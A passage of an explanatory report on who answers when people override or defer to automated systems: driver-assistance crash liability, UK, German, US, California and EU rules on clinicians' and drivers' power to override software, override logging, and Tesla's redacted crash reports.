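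Federal investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one a few months before the crash.

Vasquez fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than McGee does, because she was doing a monitoring job that Uber had designed, whereas he had sped up the car and repeatedly got round its safeguard. Yet Uber faced no charges in her case, and a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million in his. One reason is that a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court decides only whether the defendant is guilty. The Katy crash has led to both a manslaughter charge and a lawsuit, so two courts may reach different answers about the same pedal press.

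### When the maker answers for the driving

Some countries move responsibility away from the person once a car can drive without supervision, which Level 2 systems such as Autopilot cannot do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this, and the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while an approved self-driving feature is on. A company, usually the maker, has to answer to the regulator for the driving. Injured people claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the maker.

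The person must still take over when the car signals them to, but they become responsible again only after a set transition period, so a manufacturer can't escape responsibility by handing over control at the last second.

Germany leaves more responsibility with people. The registered keeper of a car is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was at fault, including during automated driving. The driver of a Level 3 car may look away from the road, but must take back control when the car prompts them to or when obvious circumstances require it. Courts will have to decide whether "obvious" means obvious to a driver watching the road or to one reading email, which the law allows.

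### Who has a reason to prevent the next crash

In an invented example, a carmaker could spend $50 million to fit a better driver-monitoring camera to all its cars. The camera would prevent five crashes that each do $20 million of harm, so it is worth having because it would prevent $100 million of harm in total. If drivers pay for all the harm, the maker saves $50 million by leaving the camera out. If the maker pays 33% of the damages, as in Benavides, it expects to pay $33 million and still saves money by leaving the camera out. The maker would have a financial reason to fit the camera if it were responsible for more than half of the harm, or if it risked one large punitive award.

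A very large award can also make companies too cautious. The Chamber of Commerce argues that the Tesla verdict will lead makers to drop safety features, and that making cars brake for hazards outside the lane would cause more needless braking, which can itself lead to collisions. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have money at stake. The Chamber's warning is more convincing for features that prevent crashes, such as emergency braking, than for lane centring, which has little proven safety benefit.

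Drivers already have a strong reason to pay attention, since they may die in a crash. McGee had that reason and had received 23 strikeouts, but he still didn't keep his eyes on the road. The threat of a lawsuit would probably have made little difference. It is more likely to influence doctors, who have time to think about it, but it may lead them to agree with the software.

American hospitals usually have to pay when a nurse they employ is negligent, so Vanderbilt already had a financial reason to make its cabinets safer. Because it settled privately, other hospitals with the same cabinets did not learn of the danger for almost a year. Heavier liability would give hospitals more reason to fix such faults, but some might find it cheaper to discipline anyone who uses an override, including nurses who are right to use one.

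## Who sets override rules and who may inspect the records

Users, employers, vendors and regulators each control part of what a person can override and who can inspect the records. Courts can make a hospital or carmaker pay for a bad override rule, but only after an injury.

| | Medical alerts | Assisted driving |
|---|---|---|
| User | Can pass a soft stop but usually can't turn the alert off for good | Can override with the wheel or pedals and switch many systems off |
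| Employer | Chooses the alerts, thresholds and hard stops, and keeps the log | Has no role unless the car belongs to a fleet |
| Vendor | Supplies the rules or model and decides which settings a hospital can change | Designs the controls, can change them in a software update, and often holds the data |
| Regulator | Oversees software that counts as a medical device, but seldom decides who can pass a particular alert | Sets rules for the controls and can demand records or a recall |
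| Court | Can order disclosure and award damages after an injury | Can order disclosure and award damages after a crash |

In hospitals the employer has the most day-to-day power, so nurses worry that managers can see too much of what they do. The manufacturer has the most power in cars, which leads crash investigators to complain that carmakers reveal too little.

### The Right to Override Act

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), or S. 2997, would give American clinicians an explicit power to overrule software. Senator Edward Markey introduced it on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate's health committee the same day. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), showed no further action by late August 2026. All three sponsors are Democrats.

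Under the bill, a hospital would have to let a health professional override an output "in a timely manner" if she judges at the time that overriding it is appropriate for the patient. The clinician makes that decision, within her scope of practice (the work her licence allows), whereas National Nurses United's bill of rights left open who decides. Her employer couldn't fire her for the override or punish her in less obvious ways, such as a worse schedule or a lost promotion. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, and up to ten times that for repeat violations. The clinician could also sue, but she could still face a malpractice claim if the override hurt someone.

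The bill defines the software to include algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as trained models, so it would probably cover an ordinary drug-interaction alert, and perhaps a hard stop on a 38-tablet dose. A doctor who believed the dose was right would then need a quick way past the stop. Calling a pharmacist might be quick enough, but the bill doesn't define "timely". Since the bill protects only decisions based on judgment, a hospital could argue that it may still block a dose nobody meant to order. Congress would do better to state this in the bill, because the case for hard stops is strongest for such slips.

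The bill would also require each hospital to have a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members from any union that represents the staff. The committee would meet at least four times a year to review how the hospital was applying its override policy. The hospital would have to consider the committee's suggestions but could reject them. The committee could only recommend turning an alert off, whereas the university's review board in Philadelphia had the power to stop Strom's trial when patients missed drugs they needed.

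### What California enacted, and what it cut

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. The section never uses the word "override", but it requires these facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to perform by itself a clinical task that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing one.

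Earlier drafts were much stricter. A March draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have barred AI from any activity requiring professional judgment. By late April, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the bill instead required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional "exercises" independent judgment when approving it. The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that lawmakers first changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise". A later amendment added "reasonable steps" and deleted the ban on decisions based solely on the output.

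The weaker wording could matter to the doctor who has half an hour to approve 100 recommendations. Under the April wording, her clinic would have had trouble defending the 90 she approved without checking, but now it can argue that she was able to reject any of them. Her lawyer could reply that nobody is able to judge 100 cases in half an hour, and the phrase "reasonable steps" leaves a licensing board or court to settle that argument. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, summarizes the new law as ensuring that a provider "exercises" judgment, which makes the law sound stricter than it is.

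The changes won over some opponents. In May, Farouk (2026) wrote on behalf of the state's hospitals in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, urging the Assembly to vote no and arguing that these tools save lives when clinicians stay in charge. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists the association as neutral on the amended bill. The state's medical association also dropped its opposition, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report based on the Mercury News. According to the same report, it is unclear whether the law bans anything that hospitals do with AI now. Neither the nurses' association that sponsored the bill nor a spokesman for its author, Mia Bonta, gave an example of a current practice it would ban.

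Enforcement is also limited. Doctors who violate the law answer to the state's medical boards, and licensing boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The section sets no fine for a hospital that gives its nurses too little freedom to use their own judgment, though some earlier versions would have made violations by hospitals and clinics a crime.

The law may not cover most of the alerts that clinicians override. Its definition of artificial intelligence comes from a statute that the California Legislature (2024) passed two years earlier, which requires that a system "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A sepsis model does this, but a table of drug interactions arguably does not, so a hospital could say that its interaction alerts fall outside the law.

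### The protection Newsom vetoed

A companion bill, AB 2575, was closer to the federal proposal. An early version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), would have required hospitals to tell staff that they could override the software. According to a later California Legislature analysis, the bill would have banned retaliation "based solely on" a worker's decision to override an output or rely on it. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software caused the harm. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes how operators take the blame in public opinion, and this clause would have limited one way of shifting blame to them in court.

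A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, discussed concerns that the bill might shield workers from professional accountability and make employers solely accountable. Lawmakers then amended the bill to state that workers still had to meet the standard of care.

Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. According to Holland & Knight, he thought the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He had a point about "solely", because a hospital can nearly always find a second reason for discipline, such as late paperwork. The federal bill avoids that problem by banning punishment "because" of an override. It also requires less medical expertise, since officials would mostly have to decide whether the clinician sincerely thought the override was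 appropriate and was acting within her scope of practice. Neither objection applies to the clause on blaming clinicians, so lawmakers could reintroduce it as a separate bill.

AB 1979 gives California nurses some assurance that they can use their judgment, but no specific protection from discipline for how they use it. Another new law, SB 947, will help a little from July 2027 by barring employers from disciplining or firing people based on software output alone. If a dashboard flagged a nurse for overriding too many alerts, her manager would need other evidence before disciplining or firing her.

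### Article 14 of Europe's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training, authority and support.

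Article 14 goes further than California's law because it puts duties on the vendor and mentions what people need to know as well as what they may do. But it doesn't set a minimum time for checking an output or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Even if a vendor supplied a clear display and a stop button, and a hospital trained its doctors, the doctors might still miss most of the mistakes. Green's proposal would require evidence that the oversight works before anyone relied on it.

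Hospitals and vendors now have longer to prepare for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review, amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for uses that the Act itself lists, including software for the triage of emergency patients, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments also delayed the rules for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

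The Act's definition of AI also depends on inference, so it probably leaves out simple alerts based on fixed rules. Most of the research on whether overrides are appropriate concerns these alerts. Of these three measures, only the stalled federal bill seems to cover them.

### Where a driver's power to override comes from

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. This rule was hard to apply to cars that steer and brake by themselves, so an amendment that took effect in 2016 set out two ways for a system to comply. The system can meet international technical rules for vehicles, such as the UN regulations, or it can let the driver override it or switch it off. The amendment therefore requires an override only for systems that don't meet the technical rules.

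A driver's power to override an automated driving system depends on which regulation covers it. UN Regulation 171, for Level 2 assistance, lets the driver take over through the steering or pedals and switch the whole system off. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver looks away from the road. The driver can still take control, but the car may weaken or ignore her input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. That is sensible at Level 3, where a driver may have just looked up from an email and grabbed the wheel in alarm, but it depends on the car predicting the collision correctly.

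The AI Act adds little to these rules for now. Most of its high-risk requirements, including Article 14, do not apply directly to AI in vehicles covered by the EU's approval laws. The European Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. Article 14 could therefore apply to a hospital's sepsis model but not directly to an ambulance's steering software.

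The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, and its carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval first. Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi that usually has no steering wheel or pedals, is now a test of that arrangement. An American safety standard requires a foot control for the brakes, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. Amazon's Zoox got an exemption for its own robotaxi without a steering wheel, limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla certified the Cybercab without an exemption and began charging for rides in Austin on 3 September 2026.

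NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. Its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) demanded sworn answers about how the company had certified the car. Failing to answer fully could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day, and anyone who falsified or withheld information could go to prison. NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

Tesla replied by 30 October but asked for its whole response to stay confidential. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that the public version contains no information. NHTSA's chief counsel can grant the request or make Tesla release a readable public version. Until the counsel decides, the public can't find out why Tesla thinks it is allowed to sell rides in a car that has no brake pedal for passengers.

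Approval in advance doesn't guarantee more openness. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 under Regulation 171, and Popa reports that the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. People in other countries could not read the reasons for the approval, even though an EU-wide vote was expected in October.

### What a useful record contains

To learn from an override, an investigator has to be able to reconstruct it. Six things matter most:

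| | A nurse dismisses a sepsis alert | A driver steers against the car |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model and the alert threshold | The software and any recent update |
| Inputs | The vital signs and test results the model used | What the cameras and other sensors detected |
| Output | The score and the advice on the screen | Steering, braking and warnings |
| User's action | What she did, and when | Which control she used, how hard, and when |
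| Reason | "Dialysis patient, fluid unsafe" | Often unknown unless someone asks her |
| Outcome | Whether he had sepsis and how he fared | A crash, a near miss or an uneventful drive |

If an override log doesn't record the system's version, old complaints can count against a system that the vendor has already fixed, and new faults can go unnoticed among old successes. Penda Health made several changes within months to the rules for when its red alerts appeared, so a log that recorded only "red alert dismissed" would have mixed quite different warnings.

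Outcomes are the hardest part to collect. A nurse who overrides an alert has probably gone home by the time the blood culture comes back, and nobody will connect the result to her override unless that is someone's job. Drivers can't type a reason while steering, but a car could prompt them to record one after parking. The records must also include cases where people followed the system's advice.

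UN Regulation 157 already requires a Level 3 car to record when the system turns on or off, when the driver overrides it and when it prompts the driver to take over, along with the software version. The entries are brief and needn't include camera data. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and hospitals that use them will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is long enough for a sepsis alert but not for a scan on which a doctor dismissed a possible cancer, because the patient may not find out for years.

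From September 2028, an amended US rule will phase in longer recording of the time before a crash, and by September 2031 it will cover new cars with recorders from most manufacturers (Haling, 2026, *NHTSA Vehicle Recorder Rule Highlights Crash Data Protocols*). But a record of the pedals alone doesn't show what the assistance software was doing.

Who holds the record also matters. Under a 2015 American law, the data in a car's crash recorder belongs to the owner or lessee. The law covers only the recorder in the car, so it is little help when the important data is on the manufacturer's servers, as it was in the Benavides case.

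### Learning from overrides without policing nurses

The Right to Override Act would require a hospital's policy to ban sharing override data about an identifiable clinician, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify. The two exceptions are using the data to tell a patient about a decision in their care, and sharing it in civil, criminal or administrative cases involving malpractice, negligence or any violation of the law. The hospital could still review how well the software performs.

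The ban would protect a nurse from a manager who wants to rank her against her colleagues, but it could hinder safety work. On a night shift with three nurses, even a ward's override total might reveal who overrode an alert. The bill also doesn't define sharing. If sharing includes passing a nurse's record to the hospital's own safety team, that team could be denied information that a lawyer suing her could obtain.

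Such a rule might make Penda's coaching campaign illegal, since managers sent clinicians their individual rates and ranks. But clinicians with the tool left about half as many visits in red after the campaign.

TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes an August 2026 poll of 202 American nurses by Black Book Research. In the poll, 65% felt that at least one AI system was watching or tracking them, and only 38% felt safe overriding AI. About half (51%) said their hospitals used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching, and a third were less willing to report a near miss.

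The poll also found that 52% had changed the timing of their notes or the order of care to avoid negative flags. If that is typical, monitoring is making hospital records less accurate. Nurses who expect a manager to read the log have a reason to pick whichever explanation sounds safest. If they do, the hospital can't learn why they disagreed with the software.

These figures are rough. TechTarget doesn't report how Black Book found its respondents, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Even in a random sample of 202, the 38% could easily be off by seven points. The other 62% may include nurses who were unsure or who had never tried to override anything. The poll also can't show that monitoring made anyone less willing to report a near miss, because it has no comparison group of nurses whose hospitals don't track them.

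An individual's override rate is a poor measure of her work. A nurse on a dialysis ward may be right to refuse fluids that a nurse on a surgical ward should give, so a difference in their override rates may reflect their patients' needs rather than the quality of their work. Someone has to read the charts to judge either nurse fairly.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences, does not run the scheme. A hospital could separate learning from discipline in a similar way by letting a small safety team see who overrode an alert and ask them why, while managers see only totals large enough to hide individuals. The team would have to report some cases, such as someone using overrides to steal drugs, and the hospital should tell staff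 in advance which ones.

An organization can disclose an event without giving managers the names of those involved. Vanderbilt could have told regulators about its automated medication cabinets without making an example of the nurse RaDonda Vaught.

### Blacked-out crash reports

American carmakers must tell the government about certain crashes involving their assistance systems. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect in June 2025. A few months earlier, Donald Trump's transition team reportedly recommended ending the requirement because it called for "excessive" data collection, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*.

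The requirement covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash therefore still counts if the driver overrides the system or the system disengages within that window, so a maker can't keep a crash out of the count by having the car hand over control at the last moment. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash in Key Largo, which would be well inside the window.

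NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information. The law firm Buchalter (2023) lists these as the software version, the narrative of what happened, and whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions its maker designed the system for). When the order was new, a company claiming confidentiality had to mark the report and send a separate request to NHTSA's lawyers (Hogan Lovells, 2021).

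Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla has blacked out the narrative in 99.9% of its crash reports every year. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of theirs.

Lambert's website, Electrek, has been working out which crashes the reports describe. The published fields still give the city, the type of road, the car, its speed and the time in UTC. His team converts the time to local time and looks for a matching fatal crash in the news. Two of the matches involve Tesla Model 3s that had stopped in live motorway lanes at night in October 2025, one near Orlando, Florida, and one in Mesa, Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further matches in November.

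A match shows that the system was on, not that it caused the crash. The two cars might have stopped because the software misread the road, which would point to a defect, or because the drivers braked. They might also have stopped because the drivers had fallen asleep or become ill and weren't responding to warnings. In that case the system would have done roughly what its designers intended, which would raise the question of whether a car should ever stop in a fast lane in the dark. The blacked-out narratives might show which of these happened.

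The number of crash reports doesn't show whose system is safest. Tesla files about 85% of them, nearly 4,000 so far, but Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Reuters that Tesla has more cars with these systems on the road and collects more crash data from them in real time than other companies. If one maker reported 400 crashes in 4 billion miles of assisted driving and another reported 40 in 200 million, the second would have a tenth as many crashes but twice as many per mile. Regulators would need the miles driven with each system on to compare makers this way. Even then, the rates could mislead, because some makers' customers may drive mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

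NHTSA also warns that companies' crash reports sometimes classed a Level 2 system as a more advanced one, or the reverse. According to Land Line, Tesla has acknowledged that limits on its data may have led it to report too few crashes.

Tesla reportedly believes that the data could mislead consumers. The raw counts could, but a fuller narrative and the number of miles driven would make them less misleading. A company has a better reason to keep its software versions secret, because competitors could use them to track how quickly it is improving. But the same information would let outsiders check whether an update had fixed a fault. It is hard to see what a competitor could learn from whether a car was on a road its system was built for, and other large makers publish their narratives without obvious harm.

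NHTSA can read everything that Tesla blacks out, so it can still find defects, but the redactions prevent anyone else from checking whether it has missed one. The agency could publish the narratives after removing names and technical details, which would leave crash victims' families with less need to hire a hacker to get information. It could also hold back version numbers for a year or so if a company showed that releasing them earlier would hurt it.

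No federal rule requires U.S. hospitals to publish a report each time an injury follows an overridden drug alert. Other hospitals with the same software may learn of the danger only if somebody sues or an anonymous tip reaches an inspector, as one did at Vanderbilt.
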